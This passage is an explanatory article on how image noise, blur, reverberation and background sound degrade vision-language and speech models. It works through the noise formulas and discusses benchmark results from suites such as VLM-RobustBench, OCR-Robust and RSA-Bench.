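For Gaussian and speckle noise, n is a random number from a bell curve centred on zero. For shot noise, k is a random count drawn from a Poisson distribution with an average of λx. The tester then clips the result, setting values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1.

Gaussian noise is equally strong in all parts of a picture. Shot noise depends on brightness, because a photon count typically varies by its square root. With λ = 25, a white pixel receives about 25 photons, give or take 5, which is an error of 0.2 on a scale where white is 1. A pixel at a quarter of full brightness receives about 6, give or take 2.5. That error is only 0.1, but it is 40% of the pixel's brightness, which is why real photographs look grainiest in the shadows. Speckle noise is proportional to brightness,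 so black areas stay clean. Impulse noise badly corrupts some pixels but leaves most unchanged. Hendrycks and Dietterich's version is a colour variant of salt-and-pepper noise.

Suppose a tester adds Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 to the photograph of the fruit bowl. About two thirds of the pixel values move by less than 0.1, or roughly 25 steps on the 0–255 scale of an ordinary image file. Engineers often express such damage as a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which compares the average squared error with the highest possible pixel value:

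PSNR in dB = 10 × log₁₀(1² ÷ average squared error)

The average squared error of Gaussian noise is σ², here 0.01, so the PSNR is 10 × log₁₀(100) = 20 dB. Doubling σ lowers it by 6 dB. These figures apply before clipping, which removes some of the noise in very dark and very bright areas. On a completely black picture, clipping would halve the squared error and raise the PSNR to 23 dB. PSNR is not comparable with the SNR of speech, because it compares the noise with the brightest possible pixel, whatever the picture's actual brightness.

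*RECAP* (2026), a paper on visual reasoning, adds image noise with σ values of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. At the highest level, 0.2 (14 dB), the noise is obvious, but a person can still identify the thing the question is about.

### How resizing changes the noise

The software around a model often shrinks a large photograph before the model divides it into patches. If it replaces each block of 4 × 4 pixels with their average, the 16 random errors partly cancel out and σ falls by a factor of four, from 0.1 to 0.025. The PSNR rises from 20 to 32 dB, and most of the visible grain disappears. A single white pixel on a mid-grey background becomes a pixel only 0.03 brighter than its surroundings.

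If the resizing software instead keeps one pixel from each block of 16 and discards the rest, the noise stays at full strength. Enlarging a small picture spreads each grain of noise over several pixels and turns it into a soft blotch.

The same σ can therefore mean very different amounts of noise in the picture the model receives. A noise level is hard to interpret unless the tester also reports the picture size and whether the noise was added before or after resizing. *RECAP* adds the noise before resizing, as a real camera would.

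The file format matters too. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved ImageNet-C as lightly compressed JPEG files, so its noisy pictures also have slight compression damage. Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026) avoided this in *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* by saving damaged pictures as PNG files, which preserve every pixel.

### Noise compared with other damage

Noise hides fine detail without systematically removing it. Blur spreads detail into its surroundings, JPEG compression discards it in small blocks, and geometric changes move it. A model that handles noise well may fail on any of the other changes, so the large suites test them alongside noise.

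Rohit Saxena, Alessandro Suglia and Pasquale Minervini published *VLM-RobustBench* in March 2026. It alters images in 49 ways. Of these, 42 come in three strengths (low, mid and high), and the other seven, such as turning the picture upside down, have only one. That makes 42 × 3 + 7 = 133 damaged versions of each test.

The researchers ran 11 open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families. They separately analysed two models that reason at length, so the main averages cover the other nine. They used two multiple-choice tests, each cut to a representative fifth of its questions. MMBench (869 questions) is mostly about what the picture shows, while MMMU-Pro (532 questions) covers specialist knowledge in 30 subjects. Removing the pictures lowered scores by an average of 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, so MMBench is the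 better test of vision.

These are the drops in percentage points. A single number is the average across the nine models, and a range runs from the least to the most affected model.

| Change | MMBench | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Darkening, high | 1.6 | not given |
| Glass blur, low | 8.1 | 5.5 |
| Mirror image | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| Inverted colours | 10.1 | 1.4 |
| Upside down | 10.3 | 4.2 |
| Elastic distortion, high | 23.2 to 28.8 | 4.0 to 13.9 |
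| Upsampling, high | 26.3 to 33.9 | 5.6 to 12.7 |

Glass blur moves pixels short random distances and smooths the result, so the picture looks as if it were seen through frosted glass. Elastic distortion stretches and squeezes small regions, and upsampling enlarges the picture. Strong darkening, which cuts brightness to a tenth, looks far more drastic than mild glass blur but did much less harm. Turning a picture upside down lowered scores more than 39 of the 42 graded changes did at their highest strength. Strong JPEG compression lowered the Qwen and InternVL models' scores by less than one point.

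One of the appendix's figures for strong darkening is wrong. The appendix reports that the Qwen models' scores fell 4.0 points and that only about 3% of their answers changed from right to wrong, but a score cannot fall by more points than the percentage of answers that became wrong. Even a drop of 4.0 points would be smaller than the 7.0 points the Qwen models lost to mild glass blur.

### What the noise operators did

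The table below lists the settings used for the four noise operators. Its last column is calculated from the formulas above, before clipping, and assumes that the paper's "scale" for shot noise is λ.

| Operator | Low | Mid | High | Typical error on a mid-grey pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian (σ) | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Shot (λ) | 25 | 10 | 5 | 0.14 to 0.32 |
| Salt-and-pepper (p) | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.05 to 0.14 |
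| Speckle (σ) | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.03 to 0.13 |

Low Gaussian noise did no measurable harm. The average MMBench score rose by at most 0.2 points, or about two questions. *VLM-RobustBench* lists the five most harmful changes for each model at each strength, and Gaussian noise is never among them.

Shot noise did more damage, and the amount depended on the model family. On MMBench, the Qwen models lost 0.6, 2.2 and 5.1 points at the three noise strengths, and the InternVL models lost 3.3, 6.0 and 12.4. At the highest strength, Gemma lost 12.9 points and the Molmo models lost 5.6. Larger InternVL models did not always lose less. At the highest strength, the 4-billion-parameter model lost 12.7 points, the 8-billion one 13.7 and the 14-billion one about 10.8, a figure calculated from the family average.

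The suite applies much more shot noise than Gaussian noise. On a mid-grey pixel, even the lowest shot setting produces a larger typical error than the highest Gaussian setting. The results therefore don't show that shot noise is harder for models than an equal amount of Gaussian noise.

### Are the models "spatially fragile"?

Saxena, Suglia and Minervini conclude that current models are "semantically strong but spatially fragile". On MMBench, they recorded 58 cases in which a model lost more than ten points, and nine resampling and geometric operators caused about two thirds of them. The same operators caused all nine such cases on MMMU-Pro. A later version of *VLM-RobustBench*, for the ICML conference, covers 15 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, and reaches the same conclusion.

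Several of the results are weaker evidence than they look, because the changes made to the images can also change the correct answers to some questions. Mirroring a picture can change the answer to a question about left and right, and it reverses any writing in the picture. Inverting the colours turns a red apple cyan, so a model that correctly answers "cyan" is marked wrong.

The effect of upsampling is harder to explain, because enlargement alone removes nothing from a picture. The paper lists enlargement factors of 1.5, 3 and 6. If the upsampling step also cropped each image to its original size, a factor of 6 would leave 1/36 of the scene, and models would lose points mostly because the evidence they needed was missing.

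Glass blur did more harm at low strength than at high strength. The InternVL models lost 9.8, 8.3 and 7.1 points as the strength increased. The paper lists only one setting for glass blur, the amount of smoothing. If the distance pixels move stayed the same, stronger smoothing would hide some of the scrambling, and the "low" version could be the harshest. This would weaken the claim that a mild change did so much damage.

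The models were also robust to ordinary geometric changes. No model had any of its five worst MMBench results on images that were rotated by up to 30 degrees, sheared or changed in perspective.

Qiu, Kan and colleagues (2025) found the same tolerance with MLLM-IC, a benchmark of 40 corruption types and 34 visual abilities. The supplement to *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models Against Image Corruptions* gives results for 11 models on a small version with 50 questions per ability. The models range from LLaVA-1.5 to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and are older than those in *VLM-RobustBench*. The 11 models averaged 65.0% on clean images. Blur lowered that average by 9.9 points, compression by 8.8, changes of texture by 8.3, noise by 7.0, changes of shape by 5.7, occlusion by 3.5, weather by 3.1, colour by 1.8 and geometric changes by only 1.1.

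In MLLM-IC, geometric changes move the whole picture in the same way, while shape changes distort separate regions by different amounts. The gap between 1.1 and 5.7 points therefore supports the conclusion that models tolerate a rotated or shifted picture quite well but have more trouble when something disturbs the local detail that makes up edges and textures. This is a narrower finding than general spatial fragility.

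Compression was nearly harmless in *VLM-RobustBench* but was the second most harmful group of corruptions in MLLM-IC. The strongest JPEG setting in *VLM-RobustBench* is quality 20. MLLM-IC spreads its five levels over the whole range of any setting that has fixed limits, so its JPEG quality probably goes well below 20. For settings without a fixed limit, such as noise strength, its highest level is the strongest at which people can still recognise the picture. A ranking of corruptions therefore depends partly on how strong the testers chose to make each one.

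Among the stronger models in MLLM-IC, noise lowered GPT-4o's score by 6.6 points, Gemini 2.0 Flash's by 8.6 and Qwen2.5-VL's by 11.8. Blur lowered all three scores more, including GPT-4o's by 16.9 points.

### Reading documents, charts and signs

Image noise is a bigger problem in tests of reading than in tests of recognizing large objects. Random errors largely average out over an apple that covers thousands of pixels in a photograph, but a decimal point on a receipt may cover only four. A misread digit can also make a whole calculation wrong.

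Cheng and colleagues' benchmark, OCR-Robust, has 812 questions that require a model to read something in a picture and reason about it. Of these, 482 cover documents, receipts, handwriting, street signs and similar material, and the other 330 cover charts, tables and geometry diagrams.

To choose their corruptions, Cheng and colleagues first tried 18 operators on six models, including GPT-5.2, with 100 questions. They matched the strengths with LPIPS, a neural network's estimate of how different two pictures look to a person. This makes the comparison between operators fairer than one based on arbitrary settings. On average, the models lost this share of their clean scores:

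- 46.1% with pixelation and 44.5% with glass blur
- 31.0% with elastic distortion and 29.2% with motion blur
- 14.2% with a slight rotation
- 14.0% with impulse noise, 11.9% with Gaussian noise and 9.1% with shot noise
- 5.8% with darkening

Noise did far less harm than blur even when the damage looked equally strong. Glass blur also had a large effect here, so the result in *VLM-RobustBench* is less likely to have come only from an odd choice of settings. But LPIPS is a neural network, and its scores for noise may differ from people's judgments. With 100 questions, the smaller differences could also be due to chance.

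Cheng and colleagues dropped pixelation because it made the letters unrecognisable and the questions effectively impossible. Their final suite also leaves out noise. It has glass blur, motion blur, elastic distortion, snow and a colour shift that moves the red, green and blue parts of the picture a few pixels apart. The main results therefore don't cover noise, but they show where small detail matters most.

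Under the most harmful condition, the 18 systems kept an average of 82.6% of their clean score on documents and similar material, and 67.6% on charts, tables and diagrams. The colour shift was a main reason for the gap, perhaps because charts often rely on thin coloured lines. Two systems with almost the same clean score on charts and diagrams could lose very different amounts in their worst conditions. Gemini 3 Flash fell from 71.5% to 61.5%, and GPT-5.2 from 71.8% to 51.5%.

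Two kinds of image corruption together can also do more harm than the sum of their separate effects. On documents, pixelation and snow together lowered GPT-5.1's score by 12.7 points, nearly twice that sum. Other pairs did less harm than the sum of their separate effects.

Heavier noise is much more destructive. Parikh, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models*, tested two open models with noise at severity 5, the highest level of an ImageNet-C-style scale:

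| Test | Qwen2.5-VL, clean | Qwen2.5-VL, noisy | LLaVA-1.5, clean | LLaVA-1.5, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 (everyday photographs) | 82.2 | 58.8 | 76.7 | 69.4 |
| MMBench | 83.1 | 54.7 | 64.0 | 54.2 |
| TextVQA (text in photographs) | 81.8 | 34.1 | 46.1 | 35.0 |
| OCRBench (reading tasks) | 82.3 | 31.7 | 31.4 | 15.8 |
| ChartQA (charts) | 83.0 | 23.4 | 18.1 | 13.2 |

Image noise cut Qwen2.5-VL's scores by more than half on all three reading tests. Blur lowered them even more than noise did, though the difference was less than a point on TextVQA and ChartQA. Some of the small print may have become unreadable to people as well, in which case the model could not have read the answer from the image.

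### Why the pictures become harder to read

In the table, Qwen2.5-VL scored 10.6 points lower than LLaVA-1.5 on noisy everyday photographs, even though it is the newer and much better model. Resizing could explain this. LLaVA-1.5 shrinks every picture to 336 pixels across, which averages out part of the noise, while Qwen2.5-VL adapts to the size of the picture and so receives more of the noise. The shrinking also makes LLaVA-1.5 poor at reading small text in clean pictures. Parikh and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the models differ in many other ways.

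*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) suggests the opposite for blur: a model with flexible resolution may hold up better, because an encoder with a fixed input size loses fine detail more easily. Parikh and colleagues' results do not fit this either, since Qwen2.5-VL also scored below LLaVA-1.5 on blurred everyday photographs. The best test would be to give one model the same noisy picture at several sizes. For *Res-Bench*, Li, Wang and colleagues built 14,400 samples to measure how stable models are when only the resolution changes.

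Another possible cause is the vision encoder, often CLIP, which turns patches into values for the language model. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* reports that Bao and colleagues found that CLIP's outputs for different images become more alike as corruption increases. The language model then has less information to tell objects apart. The same paper reports that Tu and colleagues compared 84 CLIP models and found that the encoder's design strongly affected its sensitivity to blur.

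Saxena, Suglia and Minervini also suspect the encoder. They suggest that warping and resampling disturb the arrangement of detail inside each patch, so it no longer resembles what the encoder learned in training, while noise and darkening leave the arrangement intact. They did not run an experiment to test this explanation, which fits the mild effect of rotating a whole picture only if the encoder saw enough tilted pictures in training.

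A third explanation is that models rely too much on the wording of the question. If noise obscures the fruit bowl, a model may give the number of apples that such bowls usually contain. In *Revisiting Visual Corruptions in LVLMs*, Qiu, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that this cannot be the full explanation, because corruptions that damage the shapes in a picture lead to different mistakes from those that damage its textures.

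A model can also look robust because it relies on a question's wording rather than the picture. On MMMU-Pro, Qwen3-VL-4B scored only 7.1 points higher with pictures than without them, and its average score was slightly higher with damaged pictures than with clean ones. It made little use of the pictures, so damaging them could not lower its score much. But some gains from damage may be real. *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) tested noise, blur, snow and fog on 13 datasets and found that many models can do better on pictures that people would consider worse. *Benchmarking Corruption Robustness of LVLMs* (2025) warns that many test questions barely distinguish robust models from fragile ones, so an average score can hide a loss in performance.

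### Does reasoning help?

Reasoning raises scores on both clean and damaged pictures, but it does not reduce the drop that damage causes. *VLM-RobustBench* compares three ways of running Qwen3-VL with 8 billion parameters: answering directly, reasoning step by step when prompted, and using a separate version trained to reason. On MMMU-Pro, the clean scores were 35.2%, 42.0% and 50.0%, and the average drops over all 133 conditions were about 0.5, 3.1 and 3.8 points (the first drop is calculated from other published figures).

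The reasoning version still averaged about 46% on damaged pictures, well above the direct version's score on clean ones. Its larger drop probably means it was making better use of the pictures, so damaging them lowered its score more. But its worst drop was 23.1 points, under strong upsampling, compared with 9.0 for the direct version. On MMBench, where clean scores were already about 90%, reasoning made little difference to either figure.

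Cheng and colleagues found much the same with documents and charts. Asking three open models to reason step by step raised their scores on clean images by 17 to 30 points for documents and by 5 to 27 for charts and diagrams. The gains were large partly because the standard prompt told the models to give only the answer. The share of their clean score that the models kept under the worst corruption hardly changed on charts and diagrams, and for Qwen3-VL-8B it fell from 63.2% to 59.4%.

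The share of its clean score that a model keeps can mislead when choosing between models. On charts and diagrams in the worst condition, the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B kept 62.4% of its clean score and the ordinary version kept 63.2%, but the reasoning version was more accurate, at about 49% compared with about 31%. Reasoning helps the model use the digits it has read correctly, although it cannot restore a digit the model has misread.

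Cheng and colleagues found that it did not help to extract the text with a specialised program, PaddleOCR-VL-1.5, and give only that text to GPT-5.1. On charts and diagrams, this lowered the score on clean images from 49.7% to 26.4%, presumably because a chart loses much of its meaning when only its words and numbers remain.

### Can denoising help?

In the 2019 tests, cleaning up images with a standard filter before passing them to ResNet-50 made its overall result on ImageNet-C worse. Newer methods work inside the model. Qiu, Kan and colleagues' 2026 method, which needs no extra training, compares the model's predictions for contrasting versions of the picture while the model is answering, and uses the differences to correct the answer. The versions are designed to expose errors caused by damaged shapes and textures. The researchers report consistent improvements across several models and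 benchmarks.

Parikh and colleagues change the training instead. Their method works like this:

1. The vision encoder turns a clean picture into a list of values for each patch, and a small connecting network translates these for the language model.
2. The method adds Gaussian noise to about 10% of the translated patches, choosing mainly the visually important ones, and blanks out another 2%.
3. A small extra network tries to recover the encoder's original values for those patches from the middle layer of the language model.
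4. Training rewards accurate recovery as well as correct answers, which pushes the language model to keep better track of what is in the picture.

The method uses the noise and the extra network only during training, so the finished model runs no slower. It applies the noise to internal values rather than pixels, so the model does not simply learn the corruptions in the test.

Adding a denoising task to otherwise identical training raised Qwen2.5-VL's scores on ten tests with severity-5 image noise by 1.5 to 6.4 points. LLaVA-1.5 gained 0.8 to 5.8 points. Both models also scored higher on images with blur, weather effects and digital damage.

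Much of this gain has little to do with noise, because Qwen2.5-VL also became better at reading clean images. Its average drop in score from clean to noisy images across the ten tests, calculated from the published scores, shrank only from 26.8 points to 25.7. On MMMU, an earlier version of MMMU-Pro, the drop shrank by about half, from 4.9 points to 2.3. On ChartQA it barely changed, and the improved model scored 85.4% on clean charts and 26.1% on noisy ones.

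## How much noise can speech models tolerate?

Good speech recognisers now get one or two words in a hundred wrong on clean audiobook recordings, and about three to five when music or other background sound is as strong as the voice. Errors are far more common when the noise contains other voices, when the speaker is on the far side of a room, or when the answer depends on hearing every word.

### Mixing speech and noise

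To make a noisy recording x, the tester adds a noise recording n to a speech recording s, sample by sample:

x = s + g × n

The gain g sets the strength of the noise. For a chosen SNR in decibels, it is

g = √(Pₛ ÷ (Pₙ × 10^(SNR ÷ 10)))

Here Pₛ and Pₙ are the average squared samples, or powers, of the speech and the noise. The square root of the power is the root-mean-square (RMS) level. Suppose the spoken question about the apples has an RMS level of 0.10, on a scale where the largest possible sample is 1, and the café recording has an RMS level of 0.05. Their powers are 0.01 and 0.0025, so the speech starts with four times the power of the noise.

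| Target SNR | Gain g | Noise level after scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 10 dB | √(4 ÷ 10) = 0.63 | 0.03 |
| 0 dB | √(4 ÷ 1) = 2 | 0.10 |
| −5 dB | √(4 ÷ 0.316) = 3.56 | 0.18 |

At −5 dB, the mixture has an RMS level of about 0.20. Peaks in speech and noise are often several times higher than the RMS level, and a peak five times higher would exceed the limit of 1. If the software clips such peaks to the limit, it adds harsh distortion beyond the intended noise. Turning the whole mixture down prevents this and leaves the SNR unchanged. In *FFASR*, Saini, Bezzam and colleagues (2026) limit the peaks before they measure the SNR.

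Clipping can seriously impair speech recognition even without added noise. Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Basics*, flattened the top 40% of amplitude values in recordings of read English. The average word error rate of seven recognisers, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4o Transcribe, rose from 4.1% to 15.6%.

Silence also distorts the SNR. If someone speaks for five seconds of a ten-second clip, averaging over the whole clip halves the speech power. Noise mixed in at a nominal 0 dB then has half the voice's power while the person is speaking, so the real SNR is 3 dB. Saini and colleagues avoid this by measuring both powers only while someone is speaking. Gaps in the noise have the opposite effect. If a dog barks for one second in ten, the noise during the bark has ten times its average power, so at a nominal 0 dB the bark is 10 dB stronger than the voice.

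### Why the type of noise matters

The SNR compares total power and ignores how the noise is spread over frequency and time. Most of the energy in consonants lies between 2 and 8 kilohertz. White noise is equally strong at all frequencies, so in a recording that covers 0 to 8 kilohertz, three quarters of its power falls in the consonant range. Much of the power in traffic noise is at low frequencies, which leaves the consonants clearer. Babble, the sound of many people talking at once, covers the same frequencies as the target voice and fills its pauses. A single competing voice has pauses of its own, but it adds clear words that the model may transcribe by mistake.

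Error rates depend on the type of noise, even at the same signal-to-noise ratio. At 10 dB, the baseline recogniser in *Large Language Models are Efficient Learners of Noise-Robust Speech Recognition* (2024) had a WER of 3.2% with car noise, 3.8% with traffic, 4.8% in the metro, 5.0% in a café and 8.8% with babble. For *Oído* (2026), a recogniser small enough for a five-dollar chip, car noise at 5 dB raised WER by less than 0.3 points, kitchen and living-room noise by roughly 1 to 2, and cafeteria noise, which includes other people's speech, by 4.7 to 6.0.

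A competing voice can also mislead a model through what it says. Mousavi, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models*, tested Audio Flamingo 3, a language model that takes sound as input, on questions about animal sounds. When they added a synthetic voice repeating a wrong answer, the model's accuracy fell from about 75% to about 25%, although the voice was no stronger than the original sound. This is a harsher test than ordinary background conversation, which rarely includes an answer to the question.

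Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *SEE*, looked for noise in a model's internal activity instead. Their score measures how much of that activity lies along patterns typical of noise. For Qwen2.5-Omni, it was 1.21 on clean audio. At −10 dB it rose to 1.59 with a shower running, 2.44 with white noise, 3.10 with a crowd and 3.48 with traffic. Traffic scored higher than the crowd, unlike in the transcription tests. They tuned the score to white noise, crowds, machines and traffic, so the low figure for the shower may only mean that the score does not detect that sound well.

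### Echoes are not added noise

Reverberation consists of echoes of the voice itself. Each reflection from a wall or table adds a delayed, weaker copy of the speech:

x(t) = s(t) + a₁ × s(t − d₁) + a₂ × s(t − d₂) + …

Each d is the delay of a reflection and each a is its strength. The mixture has no separate noise recording, so its SNR does not describe the damage from echoes. Testers usually report RT60 instead, the time the sound takes to fade by 60 dB. In a room with a long RT60, the end of a loud vowel can cover the quiet consonant after it. Speaking louder does not help, because the echoes get louder too.

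Tay and colleagues tested reverberation and distance separately. Simulated rooms with an RT60 of 0.4 to 1.6 seconds raised the average WER on read English from 4.1% to 9.5%. Placing the speaker 4 to 16 metres from the microphone raised it to 15.8%. Error rates were higher on Japanese conversations, where the researchers counted wrong characters instead of words, and reverberation raised them from 19.7% to 45.3%.

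*Whisper-RIR-Mega* (Goswami, 2026) also added room echoes without noise and tested five versions of OpenAI's Whisper on 1,600 audiobook clips. The WER rose by 2.3 percentage points for the largest version and 15.5 for the smallest. These figures may be unreliable, because the largest version had a WER of 29% even on the clean clips, compared with about 2% in other tests on recordings from the same collection. Only 3% of its characters were wrong, as would happen if stray punctuation made correct words count as errors.

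### Recognition from 40 dB down to −5 dB

For *Speech Robust Bench*, Shah, Solans and colleagues (2024) assembled 114 perturbations of English and Spanish speech, including environmental noise, echoes, changes of speed and pitch, and deliberate attacks. They added the environmental noise at 10, 20, 30 and 40 dB and measured the rise in WER. Whisper was the most robust model on average, ahead of Nvidia's more recent Canary. Larger models tended to be more robust than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones were trained on much more data.

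Noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB now hardly affects most leading recognisers, so newer tests use lower ratios. *Canary-1B-v2 & Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3* (2025) added music and noise to clips from LibriSpeech, a standard collection of audiobook recordings, at ratios down to −5 dB. *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence* (2026) gives results on the same test for 11 models, and the table shows the WER of seven of them, in per cent. At 100 dB, the noise is too weak to matter.

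| Model | 100 dB | 10 dB | 5 dB | 0 dB | −5 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni 30B Instruct | 1.26 | 1.49 | 1.74 | 2.75 | 7.43 |
| Qwen3-Omni 30B Thinking | 1.64 | 1.95 | 2.29 | 3.66 | 8.63 |
| Voxtral Small 24B | 1.59 | 1.87 | 2.20 | 3.68 | 8.39 |
| Audex 30B | 1.34 | 1.67 | 2.01 | 3.26 | 9.37 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 1.97 | 2.27 | 2.72 | 4.24 | 9.30 |
| Parakeet 0.6B v3 | 1.92 | 2.15 | 2.62 | 4.82 | 12.21 |
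| Canary 1B v2 | 2.18 | 2.29 | 2.80 | 5.08 | 19.38 |

When the signal-to-noise ratio fell from 100 to 10 dB, none of these models' WER rose by more than about a third of a percentage point. When it fell from 0 to −5 dB, their WER rose to between two and four times its previous level. Canary and Parakeet had nearly the same WER at 0 dB but were seven points apart at −5 dB, so a test that stopped at 0 dB would miss most of the difference. The version of Qwen3-Omni trained to reason made more errors than the ordinary one at every noise level.

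Two models not in the table, Canary Qwen and Step-Audio-R1.1, did worse at 10 dB than at 5 dB, even though 5 dB is noisier. A few very long wrong transcripts may have inflated their error rates at 10 dB.

This is a fairly gentle test. Audiobook narrators speak clearly, the added noise is not babble, and LibriSpeech has been public for over a decade, so some models may have seen the test recordings in training. Saini and colleagues avoided that last problem with new recordings that they keep private. Fifteen people read sentences in an echo-free chamber, and software simulated how they would sound from a distance in 14 furnished rooms with one or two sources of noise. These are the results for the 15 leading systems, all of them publicly released:

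| Condition | Average WER | Best to worst system |
|---|---|---|
| Close microphone, no noise | 4.4% | 3.8% to 5.4% |
| Across the room, 14 dB or more | 10.1% | 6.7% to 15.1% |
| Across the room, 8 to 12 dB | 20.5% | 13.9% to 29.5% |
| Across the room, −2 to 6 dB | 41.3% | 28.4% to 57.0% |

Even the best system got more than a quarter of the words wrong in the noisiest condition, while the error rate on the audiobook test was about 3% to 5% at 0 dB. The combination of echoes and noise is a more likely cause of this gap than accents alone, because the systems transcribed the speakers well at close range even though 13 of the 15 were not native speakers of English. The simulated rooms seem realistic, since the average WER in one office was 29.0% with measured acoustics and 27.7% with simulated ones. Having the speaker walk around raised WER by 1.3 to 2.7 points.

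These systems' scores on clean speech are within two points of each other and are a poor guide to how well they will perform on speech from across a room. Heavily compressed models, such as reduced versions of Whisper, fell furthest behind.

Models also have less margin for noise in languages they transcribe poorly. *ASR Under Noise* (2025) tested versions of Whisper adapted to Javanese and Sundanese. One had a WER of 60% on clean Javanese and 101% at 0 dB. Including noisy recordings in its training lowered the WER at 0 dB to 91% but raised it on clean speech to 65%.

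### RSA-Bench: up to four noises at once

In *RSA-Bench*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested 11 audio language models on transcription and five other tasks: recognising the speaker's gender, recognising emotion, spoken arithmetic, answering questions about spoken passages, and following spoken instructions. The models include SALMONN, Qwen2-Audio, Qwen3-Omni-Flash and an OpenAI model, which appears as GPT-4o-mini in the paper's list of models but as GPT-4o-Audio in its results.

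The researchers sorted environmental recordings into four scenes:

- The pasture has cows, dogs, hens and sheep.
- Extreme weather has rain, wind, thunder and wind chimes.
- The classroom has a ticking clock, coughing, typing and drinking.
- The outdoor scene has children playing, birds, a stream and footsteps on grass.

For each speech recording, they picked one to four noise clips from a scene, repeated or cut them to the right length, added them to the speech, and clipped any sample outside the range −1 to 1.

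It is unclear how strong the noise was. Zhang, Lin and colleagues give a formula that scales each clip to the same power as the speech. The powers of unrelated sounds add up, so K clips would give an SNR of −10 × log₁₀(K), which is 0, −3, −4.8 and −6 dB for one to four clips. But they write that they fixed the scaling factor at 1, which taken literally would leave every clip at its original volume, and the café noise from the earlier example would give an SNR of 6 dB instead of 0. Perhaps they meant an extra factor applied after matching the power. Until someone settles this, the number of noise sources is a safer measure of severity than decibels.

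Here are the outdoor results for four models with zero, two and four noise sources. Lower is better for WER, and higher is better for the other two tasks.

| Model | Transcription, WER | Spoken arithmetic, accuracy | Questions about passages, score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni | 1.7 → 48.4 → 557.2 | 91 → 40 → 5 | 81.0 → 81.0 → 73.5 |
| Step-Audio 2 | 3.9 → 20.5 → 66.7 | 75 → 26 → 6 | 81.4 → 76.5 → 61.3 |
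| MERaLiON | 2.3 → 30.9 → 76.0 | 74 → 27 → 3 | 80.7 → 77.6 → 71.1 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 50.0 → 87.0 → 118.4 | 93 → 16 → 3 | 86.6 → 86.2 → 79.2 |

The outdoor scene was the hardest. With three sources, Step-Audio 2 had a WER of 8.7% in the classroom, 14.1% in the pasture, 25.7% in extreme weather and 34.5% outdoors. Zhang, Lin and colleagues blame the children's voices, which resemble the speech the model has to follow. That would fit the results for babble, but the published comparisons do not separate the effect of the children's voices from that of the stream, a steady noise with no pauses. If the clips kept their original volume, the outdoor sounds may also have been louder.

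### Why a word error rate can reach 557%

A WER far above 100% means the model wrote a lot of extra text. Zhang, Lin and colleagues give two examples. In one, the speaker says "Why fades the lotus of the water", and the model replies by explaining the lotus as a metaphor for fleeting beauty, which gives a WER of 229% on a seven-word sentence. In the other, the model begins a sentence about "the modern organization of industry" correctly, then repeats "works" over and over.

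A few such outputs can dominate an average. In a test of 100 ten-word sentences, a single transcript with 500 extra words adds 50 points to the WER, even if the other 99 are perfect. This probably explains Qwen3-Omni's outdoor results. With three sources, its WER was 260% and Step-Audio 2's was 34%, but Qwen3-Omni solved more of the spoken arithmetic problems (18% compared with 12%), so it must have understood at least some of the speech well. A related open model with 30 billion parameters had a WER of just 7.4% at −5 dB in the audiobook test. The type of noise, the instructions and the limit on output length could all have contributed to the gap between 7.4% and 260%.

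A model can also produce less extra text without recognizing more words. The WER of the Javanese model trained on clean speech peaked at 149% at −10 dB, then fell to 122% at −20 dB. It is very unlikely to have recognized more words when the noise was ten times stronger. It more likely wrote less, which would bring its WER closer to 100%, the WER of a model that writes nothing.

Some chat models had a high WER even on clean recordings, including GPT-4o-Audio (50%) and Qwen2.5-Omni (23%). Yet they solved 93% and 89% of the clean arithmetic problems, which they could hardly have done if they had misrecognized that many words. They probably answered, commented on or reworded some of the speech instead of transcribing it. Their WER therefore depends on how well they follow the instruction to transcribe and how well they recognize speech, and a decline in either could raise it under noise.

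### Does reasoning fail before perception?

Zhang, Lin and colleagues conclude that noise harms reasoning much more than perception. They count transcribing speech and recognizing gender and emotion as perception, and doing arithmetic, answering questions about passages and following spoken instructions as reasoning.

Some results fit this. With four outdoor noise sources, Qwen3-Omni's score for recognising gender fell only from 95.9 to 88.9, while its arithmetic accuracy fell from 91% to 5%. But other results contradict it. Transcription and emotion recognition both got much worse, and a single noise source cut Qwen-Omni-Turbo's emotion recognition score from 53.0 to 22.9. Performance fell less on questions about passages, which count as reasoning. With two noise sources, Qwen3-Omni's word error rate was 48%, but its score on these questions did not drop.

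The tasks differ more clearly in how many exact words they require. A second or two of someone's voice may be enough to judge their gender. A passage often repeats or hints at the important facts, so a listener can miss many words and still answer questions about it. But to answer "660 minus 458", a listener has to hear every word correctly.

A rough calculation shows that misheard words alone can make spoken arithmetic scores collapse, without any damage to the model's reasoning. Suppose an arithmetic problem depends on six words. With one outdoor noise source, Step-Audio 2 had a WER of 7.6%. If it misheard each word with that probability, it would hear all six correctly 62% of the time (0.924⁶). It solved 75% of the clean problems, so it should solve about 47% of the noisy ones, which matches its actual score. With two sources, the same calculation gives 19%, and the actual score was 26%.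 Six words is a guess, and the arithmetic recordings are not the ones used for transcription, so the close match with one source is partly luck.

The published mistakes include errors in both speech recognition and arithmetic. Given "660 minus 458", one model calculated the area of a circle with a radius of 6 centimetres, so it had not recognised the problem correctly. Another response recognised "33.4 minus 32.56" correctly but gave the answer as 0.83 instead of 0.84. To separate the two kinds of error, a tester could give the model its own transcript of the noisy speech as text, or ask it to repeat the numbers before calculating.

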